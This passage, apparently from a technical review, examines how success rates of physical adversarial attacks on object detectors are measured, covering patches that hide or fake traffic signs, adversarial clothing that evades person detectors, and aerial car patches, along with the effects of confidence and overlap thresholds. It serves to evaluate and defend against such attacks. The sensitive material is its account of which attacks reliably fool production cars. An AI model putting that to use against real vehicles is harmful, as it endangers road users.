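It also gives the last few meters the same weight as the rest. At 25 mph and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car needs about 10 meters to stop, so a car that first stores a stop sign at 7 meters can't stop in time, though it can still show the sign on its display. Leaving out the two segments nearest the sign raises the 66% to 91%. SysHA is therefore a good model of what a driver sees on the dashboard, but it underestimates how often the attack would keep a self-driving car from stopping.

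### Fake signs need only one good moment

The two formulas can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. By frame-level rates, Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack is about three times as successful as their appearing attack on the detectors the attacks were designed for. When the model includes sign memory, the hiding attack scores 45.1% and the appearing attack 87.6%.

Whole-approach success rates can also make an improvement look minor. Zhao and colleagues had proposed putting a small pattern that works at short range inside a larger one that works from farther away. When Wang and colleagues added this design to an appearing attack, the frame-level success rate rose from under 70% to over 80%. SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already worked at some point in nearly every approach.

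A later test on production cars fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents DiffSign, a method for designing fake signs. The researchers drove two commercial vehicles past the signs ten times per scenario and counted a success if the fake speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display. The overall success rate was 97%. After each pass, they moved the car away and made sure its sign memory was empty, because a fake sign left over from one pass could have counted as a success in the next. The study used different cars and a different attack method from those in the 30 combinations, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% doesn't cleanly measure how much easier appearing attacks are.

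Attacks that change one sign into another are harder to model. Wang and colleagues point out that the result depends on whether the car replaces a stored detection with a later one. If it keeps the first detection, the label read from farthest away decides the outcome. If it updates, the nearest reading decides the outcome for a speed limit sign, and a stop sign might alternate with a wrong sign on the display. The researchers did not test which the cars do.

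### Misses come in streaks

SysHA and SysAA multiply probabilities, which is correct only if success at one moment does not make success at the next more likely. In the example with five segments at 50%, multiplying gives 3.1% for hiding and 96.9% for appearing. If an attack either worked throughout an approach or not at all, both figures would be 50%. Real approaches probably fall in between.

The passes in production cars suggest strong dependence. The three hiding attacks had an average SysHA of 12.6% on six research detectors for which the patches were not designed. If every pass in the cars had an independent 12.6% chance of success, about a third of the combinations would have had both successes and failures over their three passes, but none did. The outcome seems to depend mostly on the particular car and patch, and little on chance within a pass.

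Videos of clothing allow a more direct check. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, printed patterns on a shirt, trousers and a hat, and filmed someone walking in them from a camera 2.5 to 3 meters high. Each clip lasted about three seconds and had about 180 frames. Their main measure is the sequence-level attack success rate:

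SeqASR = average over all videos of (frames in which the detector misses the person / frames in the video)

A frame counts as a miss if the confidence is below 0.3 or the IoU is below 0.1, and the result changes with the IoU threshold. SeqASR is a frame-level rate, although its name suggests a single success or failure per video. It gives every video equal weight, so a long video can't dominate the total. With thresholds of 0.5, the patch run in the ten-frame example has a SeqASR of 90%, the same as its hiding rate.

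Zhou and colleagues also report the non-detection rate (NDR), the share of videos in which no frame reaches either the confidence or the IoU threshold. The printed clothes had a SeqASR of 86.2% and an NDR of 39.6% against YOLOv3.

Nearly 40% of the clips had no detection in any of their 180 frames. If the frames were independent, an 86.2% chance of a miss in each would make the probability of such a clip less than one in a hundred billion. The observed rate is close to what the detector would produce with about six independent chances to find the wearer in three seconds (0.862⁶ = 41%), or about one every half second. The misses clustered partly because the camera angle differed between clips, which made some clips harder for the detector throughout.

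This makes SysHA values based on a very short t doubtful. At 0.05 seconds, the formula treats successive frames from a 20 Hz camera as independent, but the clothing clips show that neighboring frames are far from independent. The published falls, such as the one from 56.8% to 6.6%, are therefore probably too steep, though some fall is correct for any car with sign memory.

The simulator study also treated misses as independent, deleting detections at random in each frame. With a 50% chance of a miss in each frame, the chance of missing the sign in six given consecutive frames is only 1.6%, so Apollo's tracker would rarely lose it. If real misses come in streaks, the tracker would lose the sign more often, and the simulator may have made the car look somewhat safer than it would be.

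### Rules between one frame and every frame

An every-frame rule can be too strict. A patch that fails in just one frame counts the same as one that never works, and the rule gets harder to satisfy as the video gets longer. The 39.6% NDR for the clothes applies to three-second clips, and a guard watching someone cross a parking lot would see them for much longer.

Zhou and colleagues add a measure of how badly an attack fails at its worst. For each video, they average the detector's confidence over the tenth of the frames in which it is most confident about the person. They call this the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), after a measure of extreme losses in finance. A lower value is better for the attacker. In the ten-frame example, the top tenth is just frame 8, so the CVaR is 0.75 for the patch and 0.90 for the blank sheet. For the printed clothes, the CVaR averaged 0.52, well above the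 confidence threshold of 0.3, although the detector missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames.

The stricter rules also show differences between designs that frame counts understate. Zhou and colleagues made a second set of clothes without the part of their method that optimizes over whole walking sequences. SeqASR fell only from 86.2% to 71.3%, but NDR fell from 39.6% (19 of 48 clips) to 4.2% (2 clips).

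The longest undetected stretch is another compromise. It measures how long the attack keeps the object hidden without a break, even if the detector occasionally finds it. Cao and colleagues used this measure to test four patches, each printed on a sheet of A4 paper and attached to the chest of a person standing still. A car approached from 20 meters away at about 7 km/h until it reached the person, while a phone inside the car filmed at 30 frames per second.

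| Patch | Longest undetected stretch | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thys and colleagues | 12 frames | 0.40 seconds |
| NAP, a patch designed to look natural | 5 frames | 0.17 seconds |
| Huang and colleagues (T-SEA) | 9 frames | 0.30 seconds |
| Cao and colleagues | 69 frames | 2.30 seconds |

The new patch is clearly the best of the four in this test, but the 69-frame gap in detection covers less than a quarter of the approach, which took about ten seconds, or 300 frames. The gap came in the last 4 meters. At 7 km/h, a car can stop within half a meter or so, so a detection just before the gap would leave plenty of room if the software acted on it. At 50 km/h, the car would need about 16 meters to stop, so a detection in the last 4 meters would come too late. The car would also cover those 4 meters in about 0.3 seconds, so the gap would last fewer than ten frames. The length of a gap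 is therefore hard to interpret without the speed and the distance at which it began.

Cao and colleagues report one number per patch, without its spread over repeated drives. They argue that any image with a completely undetected pedestrian should count as a success for the attacker, because the US federal rule on automatic emergency braking requires cars to pass every run of the mandated pedestrian tests. The rule better supports giving each approach a single pass or fail, since a car passes a braking test by avoiding the pedestrian, even if its detector misses the pedestrian in some frames.

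### The case for counting frames

Most researchers still count frames because object-level counting is slow. A single video gives hundreds of frames in a few seconds, whereas Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to drive past 14 signs three times each, taking signs down and putting new ones up in between. They estimate that thirty passes per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the sunlight would change enough to affect the results.

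Frame-level rates are also easier to reproduce. Anyone with the video and a public detector can repeat the count, or do it with a newer detector. Results from production cars are much harder to check. Wang and colleagues list five car models, four of which they tested, but under an agreement with the companies they do not disclose which results belong to which model. Another team could not deliberately repeat the test on C2, and by then a software update might have changed how the car responds.

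The result of a whole-car test also depends on everything built around the detector. If an attack fails, the detector may have resisted the patch, or the patch may have fooled the detector almost all the time but the car's sign memory made up for it. A defense researcher who wants to improve the detector needs to know which. Frame-level rates isolate the detector and don't depend on one maker's choices about memory or braking. Wang and colleagues write that their formulas are meant to show how sign memory affects the judgment of an attack, not to deny the value of frame-level metrics.

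Their formulas also need frame-level rates broken down by distance. Readers can calculate SysHA and work out whether the misses fall before the braking point if they have the rates for all six distance segments, but not if they know only that an attack succeeds in 56.8% of frames. The longest undetected stretch and the tracker's output depend on the order of the hits and misses, so they require the result for each frame in sequence. A file with the confidence and IoU of the best box in every frame, like the table for the ten-frame example, would let readers apply any of these rules themselves.

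## How the confidence threshold moves the result

Every count of missed objects depends on the confidence threshold, whether the tester counts frames or whole approaches. Raising the threshold discards boxes with lower confidence. Some of these may be correct detections, so the hiding rate rises or stays level, and a hiding attack can look stronger. An appearing attack can look weaker, because a higher threshold also discards boxes around fake objects.

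The table shows both effects in the ten-frame example, with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Confidence threshold | Frames missed, patch | Frames missed, blank sheet | Frames with a misplaced box, patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 20% | 0% |

The last column covers frames 5 to 7, in which the detector reports a person in the wrong place. An attacker who wanted false detections would have a success rate of 30% at a threshold of 0.5 and 0% at 0.8.

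The hiding rate changes only when the threshold passes the score of a well-placed box. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 passes three such scores (0.30, 0.35 and 0.40) and adds 30 percentage points to the rate. From just above 0.40 up to 0.75, the rate stays at 90%. The rate is at least 40% at any threshold, because the detector has no well-placed box in frames 5, 6, 7 and 10. A threshold of 0.95 would make the detector miss every frame of the control run too.

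### Thresholds in use, and the reasons for them

Xu and colleagues tested their printed T-shirt against YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, both at a confidence threshold of 0.7. They argue that anyone who deploys a person detector has to find by trial a threshold that balances detections against false alarms. At 0.7, both detectors still found more than 97% of people in normal clothing. The shirt evaded YOLOv2 in 57% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 47%.

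The detector finds 97% of people at a threshold of 0.7, so 0.7 is not too high, but it may not be low enough. At 0.5 the detector would find at least as many people, and the shirt would do no better and probably worse. Only the number of false alarms could justify staying at 0.7, and the paper's explanation doesn't give that number. The paper does plot the detection rate against the threshold, for both normal clothes and the adversarial shirt, so readers can look up other settings.

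In their digital tests, they also required the detector to find a second person in normal clothes for a frame to count as a success. This limits how much a high threshold can help the attacker, because a frame no longer counts as a success once the threshold is so high that the detector misses the second person too.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made clothes from printed fabric and aluminum film to fool detectors that use both an ordinary camera and a heat camera. They set the confidence threshold at 0.6, explaining only that earlier papers used similar settings. The clothes had physical success rates of 61.2% to 79.2%, depending on the detector, but the detectors also missed 9.4% to 19.6% of people in ordinary clothes. At the same threshold, the detectors missed at most 0.4% of people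 in ordinary clothes in the digital tests, which used rendered images. The researchers shot the physical footage from up to 15 meters away, at different times between morning and nightfall.

Other researchers chose lower thresholds. Mei and colleagues used 0.2 in physical tests on 18 aircraft, reasoning that detectors usually run at around 0.45, so an aircraft hidden at 0.2 would also be hidden at the usual setting. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographs of printed patches that make detectors report false objects, counts only false detections that score above 0.30, which it describes as the standard threshold for models in Google's TensorFlow collection. Chen and colleagues had used the same value for their stop signs to make their test stricter. For an appearing attack, though, a threshold this low makes success easier, because weak false detections count.

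The threshold can also shape the attack. The training objective of Xu and colleagues includes a confidence floor and treats any box below it as if it scored at the floor, so lowering the box's confidence further does not improve the objective. With a floor of 0.7, a pattern could leave its wearer with a confidence of 0.65, which counts as a success at a threshold of 0.7 but a failure at 0.5.

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gives a digital example, in which a program adds pixel noise to an image step by step and can stop once the detector returns no boxes. In one image, 90 steps hid every object at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.25 the detector still returned inaccurate boxes. Fooling a detector set to a lower threshold required more distortion.

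### Six detectors at different thresholds

Liang and colleagues measured how much the confidence threshold affects the success rate of patches on people. They optimized a separate patch for each detector and pasted it onto 331 test images, each showing one person. They calculated the success rate using only images in which the detector found the person when a plain gray square replaced the patch.

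The first three detectors in the table are closed-set, meaning they choose from a fixed list of classes. The other three are open-vocabulary, meaning they score how well each region of the image matches a written description, here "person". Liang and colleagues tested the two groups at different sets of thresholds, with only 0.1 in common.

| Confidence threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO Tiny | Grounding DINO Base |
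| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 67.2% | 40.7% | 34.7% | 11.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | – | – | – | 16.8% | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 56.7% | 49.8% | – | – | – |
| 0.3 | – | – | – | 18.2% | 63.6% | 54.9% |
| 0.4 | – | – | – | 23.1% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 65.3% | 61.9% | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 83.8% | 67.9% | 68.6% | – | – | – |

The rate rises with the threshold for every detector, but by very different amounts. It rises by about 17 points for YOLO11s between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.7, and by about 77 points for Grounding DINO Tiny between 0.1 and 0.4.

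The two patches seem to work differently. YOLO11s had no well-placed box for about two-thirds of the people even at a threshold of 0.1, so raising the threshold had little effect. Grounding DINO Tiny still drew a well-placed box around nearly everyone, but for roughly half of the people the box's confidence was between 0.2 and 0.4.

The confidence threshold can change which detector looks more robust. At a threshold of 0.1, Grounding DINO Tiny looks more robust than YOLO-World (4.5% against 11.1%), but at 0.3 it looks far less robust (63.6% against 18.2%).

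The low rates at 0.1 also make the detector look more robust than it is because of how Liang and colleagues count detections. They count the person as found if any "person" box above the threshold overlaps them enough, and they don't penalize extra boxes. A detector that covered the image with low-confidence boxes would look very robust, although nobody could use its output.

The threshold also affects how detectors compare with the vision-language models in the same study, which return no confidence score and so have one fixed failure rate. The most vulnerable of these models, InternVL3-2B, failed on 57.7% of its images. It did worse than two of the six detectors when the thresholds were 0.5 for closed-set detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary detectors, the settings that Liang and colleagues consider conventional. It did worse than five detectors when the thresholds were lowered to 0.25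 and 0.2, and worse than only one when they were raised to 0.7 and 0.4.

For vision-language models, the wording of the request is a setting comparable to the confidence threshold. With the patch unchanged, other ways of asking for the person lowered InternVL3-2B's failure rate to as little as 28.0% and raised MiniCPM-V 4.6's from 9.2% to as much as 42.7%.

### Why 0.5 means different things on different detectors

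Confidence scores are comparable across detectors only if the detectors assign them in the same way, and most don't. An open-vocabulary detector's score reflects how similar a region is to a phrase, while a closed-set detector's score comes from training on a fixed set of labels. Both can rank their own boxes well even if their scores fall in different parts of the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose detector A gives pedestrians in clean images a confidence of 0.9 and detector B gives them 0.6. Their owners set the confidence thresholds at 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, where both detect every pedestrian and raise equally few false alarms. A patch cuts every score by a third, to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. At a shared threshold of 0.5, A still detects every pedestrian but B detects none. At the owners' thresholds, both still detect every pedestrian.

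Using each detector's recommended threshold avoids this mistake and tests the detector as people run it. But sources disagree about the recommended value. Liang and colleagues used 0.5 for YOLO11s and YOLO26s, while the Ultralytics default is 0.25. At 0.25, the two rates would be 73.1% and 56.7% instead of 78.3% and 65.3%. Whoever set a software default also may not have weighed misses against false alarms.

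A fairer method would set each detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on clean footage, for example one false box per hundred images, and then compare the hiding rates. The thresholds would differ, but the people who deal with the false alarms would have the same workload. Xu and colleagues' check that both detectors find over 97% of normally dressed people is a step in this direction, but it only sets a minimum for clean detections and doesn't match the false-alarm rates.

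### Showing every threshold, or averaging over them

*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) avoided choosing a threshold. The researchers printed a repeating pattern on cloth and had a tailor make T-shirts, skirts and dresses from it, so that a camera would see part of the pattern from any side. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera two meters away, and the researchers labeled 192 frames per garment by hand.

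A recall-confidence curve gives the detector's recall at each confidence threshold. The hiding rate is one minus the recall, so readers who know their own system's threshold can look up the result that applies to them. This curve is the best alternative to reporting a single threshold because it loses the least information. Its main weakness is that it omits false boxes, so it can't show whether a low threshold would be usable. If the curves for two patches cross, neither patch is better at every threshold.

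In their tables, Hu and colleagues summarize the curve as the mean attack success rate (mASR), the average of the hiding rates at confidence thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. Against YOLOv2, the adversarial T-shirt had an mASR of 74.3%, compared with 8.7% for a pattern of random colors. The shirt's mASR fell from 79.1% at 1.6 meters to 25.7% at 7 meters.

In the ten-frame example, the mASR is 78% for the patch and 18% for the blank sheet, if a box that scores exactly the threshold counts as kept. The 78% is close to what a much simpler calculation gives. A frame whose best well-placed box has a confidence of 0.35 counts as missed at every threshold above 0.35, which is 65% of the range from 0 to 1. Averaged over all thresholds and frames, the hiding rate is therefore:

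mean hiding rate = 1 − (mean confidence of the well-placed boxes, counting 0 for frames without one)

In the example, that mean confidence is 0.215, which gives an mASR of 78.5%. The mASR is therefore nearly an average confidence with a requirement on the box's location.

Very different attacks can therefore have the same mASR. Suppose one patch lowers the detector's confidence to 0.55 in every frame. The detector misses the person at four of the nine thresholds (0.6 to 0.9), so the mASR is 44%, although a system running at 0.5 would detect the person in every frame. Another patch removes the box completely in four of every nine frames and leaves the confidence at 0.95 in the rest. Its mASR is also 44%, but it hides the person in 44% of frames at all nine thresholds.

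An mASR near 0% or 100% is unambiguous. When the wearer faced toward or directly away from the camera, the mASR was about 100%, so the clothes worked at essentially every threshold from 0.1 up.

Averaging over the same nine thresholds doesn't put detectors on a common scale either. With the random-color clothes, the mASR was zero for Faster R-CNN, so that detector must have given the wearer a well-placed box with a confidence above 0.9 in every frame. YOLOv2's scores were lower in some frames, although the clothes weren't designed to fool either detector. Hu and colleagues allowed for this difference when they optimized their patterns, accepting boxes above 0.5 for the YOLO models but only above 0.75 for Faster R-CNN. The mASR makes no such adjustment and gives thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 equal weight for both.

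### Measuring the fall in confidence

Some researchers skip the count of missed objects and report how far the scores fall. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, studied patches that hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector looking down from above. They use two measures based on objectness scores:

Average objectness reduction rate (AORR) = average over detected objects of (clean score − score with patch) / (clean score)

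Objectness score ratio (OSR) = (mean score in frames with the patch) / (mean score in frames without it)

Woo and Lee chose AORR for their digital tests because their optimizer tries to reduce the objectness score, while mAP also depends on thresholds, NMS and shifts in the position of the box. They used OSR for physical tests because nobody can film exactly the same aerial frame with and without a printed patch. Both choices are reasonable for measuring whether the optimization worked.

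Neither measure, however, shows how many cars the detector no longer finds. If a patch lowers the objectness of ten cars from 0.95 to 0.55, the AORR is 42%, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector still finds all ten.

The two measures can also give different results for the same footage. In the ten-frame example, using confidence in place of objectness, the OSR is 0.53, a fall of 47%. The AORR over all ten frames is 32%, because the slight rise from 0.10 to 0.15 in frame 1 counts as a reduction of −50%. If the tester includes only frames in which the detector found the pedestrian with the blank sheet at a threshold of 0.25, the AORR is 50%. The AORR therefore still depends on the threshold for counting an object as detected.

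Woo and Lee also report mAP for their digital tests. Without a patch, the mAP was 56.22%. They optimized each patch with and without simulated weather, such as fog and rain.

| Position of the patch | AORR, no weather | AORR, weather | mAP, no weather | mAP, weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the roof | 72.59% | 53.76% | 5.98% | 4.10% |
| Around the car | 85.51% | 79.37% | 7.46% | 4.93% |
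| On both sides of the car | 67.43% | 66.46% | 10.85% | 5.54% |

The weather-trained roof patch has the lowest AORR and the lowest mAP of the six patches, so it ranks as the weakest by AORR and the strongest by mAP. Woo and Lee conclude from the AORR that training with simulated weather does not improve the patches, but by mAP it improved them in all three positions.

The OSR values reported for the printed patches range from 0.197 to 0.748, but there is no count of the frames in which the detector lost the car. If the objectness without a patch averaged 0.95, an OSR of 0.343 would mean an average of about 0.33 with it. That is above a threshold of 0.25 and below one of 0.5, but the average doesn't show how many frames fall on each side of either threshold. The caption of these results cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), so they may come from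 that paper.

The 2021 paper also defines a normalized detection rate (NDR), which, unlike OSR, addresses missed cars. It is based on the share of frames in which the car's objectness passes a chosen threshold, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Zhou and colleagues' non-detection rate for clothing has the same abbreviation, but a higher value there means a stronger attack.

### Average precision and the hiding rate can move independently

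AP can't replace the hiding rate, and neither number can be calculated from the other. Suppose ten photographs each show one person, and a detector returns one well-placed box per photograph, with confidences between 0.60 and 0.90, and no false boxes. If a patch halves every confidence, AP stays at 100% because the ranking is the same, but the hiding rate at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 0% to 100%.

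A patch can also lower AP without hiding anyone. Suppose a different patch leaves the ten original boxes unchanged but adds nine false "person" boxes to each photograph, all with a confidence of 0.95. The hiding rate is still 0%, because the detector finds all ten people. But the 90 false boxes rank above the 10 correct ones, so interpolated AP drops to 10%.

The first result also depends on the minimum confidence used to compute AP. With a minimum of 0.5, halving the confidence scores would lower AP from 100% to zero.

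Reporting AP together with the hiding rate can help a detector's owner decide whether to lower the confidence threshold. If AP stays high while the hiding rate jumps, the patch has mostly lowered the scores, and a lower threshold would recover the missing people with few extra false alarms. If AP also drops sharply, a lower threshold will probably either fail to recover them or add many false boxes.

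## How the overlap rule moves the result

At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, a confident box around a pedestrian's head and shoulders counts as a miss, as if the detector had returned nothing. Raising the threshold turns more boxes into misses, which makes a hiding attack look more effective.

The table shows results for the ten-frame example at several IoU thresholds. The frame counts use a confidence threshold of 0.5, and the AP columns use interpolated AP over all boxes. A box whose IoU equals the threshold counts as correct.

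| IoU threshold | Frames missed, patch | Frames missed, blank sheet | AP, patch | AP, blank sheet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 60% | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 20% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 20% | 43% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 20% | 23% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the IoU threshold to 0.1 reduces the hiding rate from 90% to 60% because the boxes in frames 5 to 7, which overlap the pedestrian by 0.30 to 0.45, now count as detections. AP rises even more, from 43% to 90%, because three high-ranking false positives now count as correct and only frame 10 still lacks a correct box.

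At an IoU threshold of 0.9, the detector also fails on every frame of the control run, because its boxes with the blank sheet have an IoU of 0.85. This lowers the control run's score under the common practice of averaging AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The average is 23% for the patch run and only 80% for the control run.

The two thresholds also interact. With a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an IoU threshold of 0.1, the detector misses the pedestrian in three frames with the patch and two with the blank sheet, so the patch accounts for only one missed frame. Depending on the thresholds, the hiding rate for the same video can be 90% or 30%. The IoU threshold can also change whether the attack succeeds over the car's whole approach. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, lowering the IoU threshold to 0.1 moves the first detection from frame 8 to frame 5, early enough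 for a car that has to start braking by frame 7.

### The same clothes at four thresholds

Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, designed AdvCaT camouflage clothing by optimizing its pattern on a 3D model of a dressed person. In their digital tests, they rendered the person from 37 angles in front of photographs and ran Faster R-CNN with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The attack succeeds on an image if no box above that confidence reaches the IoU threshold.

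The AdvCaT paper compared its pattern with older ones, repeating the patches across the clothes so they would be visible from every side. AdvTexture is the repeating pattern that Hu, Huang and colleagues published in 2022.

| Pattern on the clothes | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random camouflage | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 69.3% | 72.3% | 75.8% | 86.0% |
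| NAP (natural-looking patch) | 42.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% | 67.4% |
| AdvTexture | 1.4% | 21.7% | 87.1% | 100.0% |
| AdvCaT | 95.2% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

AdvTexture is the best pattern in the table at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and the worst of the four attacks at 0.1. The difference between its rates at 0.3 and 0.1 means that in 65% of images, the best-placed confident box had an IoU between those two values. If such a box lies entirely inside the ground-truth box, it covers 10% to 30% of the ground-truth area. At 0.01, AdvTexture barely outperforms random camouflage, so the detector almost always put a confident box somewhere on the wearer.

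Earlier work used an overlap threshold of 0.5 because its test photographs showed several people, and a looser rule can match one person's box to a neighbor. Hu and colleagues rendered one person per image, which removed that risk. They argue that 0.5 overestimates how well attacks work, because a fairly large box can fall below it and still be strong evidence that the detector found the person. They considered 0.01 too noisy and used 0.1 for the rest of the paper.

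Choosing an IoU threshold of 0.1 also favors their own pattern, which leads by 27 points at 0.1 and trails slightly at 0.5. But the argument for 0.1 doesn't depend on which pattern does best, and readers who disagree can use another column. The low threshold also makes their physical result more convincing, because the miss rate at 0.5 could only be the same or higher. Three actors in the printed clothes turned slowly three meters from a camera, and at 0.1 the detector missed them in 85.9% of 192 frames.

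A later test by Zhou and colleagues did not reproduce the collapse of AdvTexture. They used simulated walking videos to compute SeqASR, their measure of the average share of missed frames per video, for several kinds of clothing at the same four IoU thresholds.

| Clothing | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvTexture | 76.9% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 82.3% |
| AdvCaT | 38.8% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 41.5% |
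| Zhou and colleagues | 87.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 96.3% |

In this test, AdvTexture loses only about five points between overlap thresholds of 0.5 and 0.01, and AdvCaT, nearly perfect in its own paper, fails in most frames. The detector was YOLOv3 instead of Faster R-CNN, the confidence threshold was 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the camera looked down at the walker from 40 to 70 degrees, and any of these differences could matter. A pattern's sensitivity to the overlap rule therefore depends on the test, so a correction factor worked out in one paper can't be applied to another.

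Zhou and colleagues interpret the rise in their own rate, from 87.3% to 96.3%, as a sign that their clothes also disrupt the detector's ability to locate the body. That is plausible, but the rise also means that in about 9% of frames the detector still placed a confident box on or near the wearer. In this test, their clothes outperform the older patterns at every threshold, but their success rate depends more on the overlap rule.

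In the same results, the hiding rate for another pattern, AdvGAN, falls from 40.9% to 40.7% as the IoU threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A stricter rule can't lower the hiding rate on the same videos, so the researchers may have rendered new videos for each threshold. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore not meaningful in these results.

### Boxes on part of a person

Testers can count a box that covers only part of a person separately from no box. In their photographs of people with printed posters and shirts, Wu and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the detector returned no box for the person, a partial success if it returned a box covering less than 50% of the person, and a failure if it detected the person.

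Taken literally, "covering" measures how much of the pedestrian lies inside the box, while IoU also depends on how much of the box lies outside the pedestrian. A box that covers 60% of a pedestrian can have an IoU of 0.43, so it would count as a detection under the coverage rule and as a miss at an IoU threshold of 0.5. A box around the whole street would also count as a detection under the coverage rule, because it covers the pedestrian completely. In the ten-frame example at a confidence threshold of 0.5, if the three misplaced boxes cover less than half of the pedestrian, the patch has 60% successes, 30% partial successes and 10% failures.

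The three outcomes helped Wu and colleagues explain why their shirts lowered AP more than they raised the success rate, which was that a detector that still found the wearer tended to return several fragmented boxes. Sweatshirts with the best pattern had a success rate of about 50% against YOLOv2, the detector they were designed for.

Cao and colleagues base an argument against the usual measures on fragmented boxes. Suppose a pedestrian's ground-truth box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. Under attack, the detector returns one box around the top 90 pixels and another around the bottom 90. The boxes don't overlap, so NMS keeps both. Each has an IoU of 0.45, so at a threshold of 0.5 both count as false detections and the pedestrian counts as missed. AP for this image is zero and the hiding rate is 100%, although the two boxes together cover 90% of the ground-truth box.

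Cao and colleagues also object to counting a person as missed when the detector draws a single loose box, for example around the upper body only. AP and the ordinary success rate (the share of people without a correct box) use the same IoU threshold, so both count a person with fragmented or loose boxes as missed. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would still slow down or stop for such boxes, and that the attack has therefore not endangered anyone.

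They blame the way researchers optimize patches. Most training objectives only lower the detector's scores, so if a patch suppresses the well-placed boxes, a smaller box with a middling score can survive NMS and become the output. In a pilot experiment, lowering only the IoU brought it down to about 0.6 and hid nobody, even in one image. Their own objective multiplies a box's scores by its IoU and minimizes the largest product. It does not always remove the smaller boxes, and some of their failed attacks left one box on the head and another over the patch and lower body.

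### A rule that no box may touch

The remedy from Cao and colleagues is the practical attack success rate (PASR). It has two steps. A person counts as hidden only if every predicted box has an IoU of exactly zero with that person's ground-truth box. An image then counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden:

PASR = (images in which at least one person has no box touching them) / (images in which the detector found at least one person before the attack)

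In the ten-frame example at a confidence threshold of 0.5, frames 1 and 2 don't count because the detector misses the pedestrian in them even when the sheet is blank. Of the other eight, no box touches the pedestrian in frames 3, 4, 9 and 10, so the PASR is 4/8 = 50%. An ordinary success rate for the same eight frames, with an IoU threshold of 0.5, is 7/8 = 87.5%.

PASR is a very strict hiding rate when an image contains one person, but with several people the zero-overlap rule can count a hidden person as detected. Suppose two pedestrians walk side by side and the patch completely removes one pedestrian's box. If the other pedestrian's box extends a few pixels into the missing pedestrian's ground-truth box, the IoU is above zero and the hidden pedestrian counts as detected. This happens because the PASR formula ignores which person a box belongs to, and the problem is worst in crowds.

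The image-level step has the opposite effect. If the detector misses one of ten people in an image, the ordinary success rate is 10%, but PASR counts the image as a full success. Suppose a patch has a 20% chance of completely hiding each person, independently of the others. PASR for the same patch is then 20% on images of one person and 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% on images of four.

Cao and colleagues call PASR the most stringent criterion, which is true per person, but per image it can be more lenient than the measure it replaces. When they tested a patch of random noise as a baseline, its PASR was higher than its ordinary success rate for seven of the eight detectors in that comparison, for example 23.1% against 17.0% for Faster R-CNN. A person whom no box touches also counts as missed at an IoU threshold of 0.5, so the higher PASR must come from counting images instead of people.

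| Average over eight detectors | Ordinary success rate | PASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| Patch of Cao and colleagues | 56.7% | 48.9% |

The strict per-person rule has the larger effect for the strong patch, which leaves many loose boxes, while the lenient per-image rule has the larger effect for random noise. A useless patch therefore gets a PASR of roughly 20% in this test, so every other score is best read after subtracting those 20 points.

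PASR still provides information that AP doesn't. The T-SEA patch that Huang and colleagues optimized on YOLOv2 cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 53.4%, compared with 82.5% for random noise. Its PASR was 26.0%, only three points above that of the noise. The patch looks like a serious attack on Faster R-CNN by AP, but it made people vanish completely in only slightly more images than noise did. PASR also changes the ranking of some other published attacks.

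A simpler fix would still count per person and match each predicted box to at most one person, as the PASCAL VOC procedure does, but with an IoU threshold of 0.1. A box matched to a neighbor could then not cancel a miss. The tester would also report the rate at a threshold of 0.5. The gap between the two rates is the share of people with only a loosely placed box, which is 30 percentage points in the ten-frame example.

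### When a misplaced box is the worse outcome

All of these looser rules assume that a box in roughly the right place is good enough, but some systems need an accurate box. Cao and colleagues say that a slight overlap would make a car cautious, but they did not test this with driving software.

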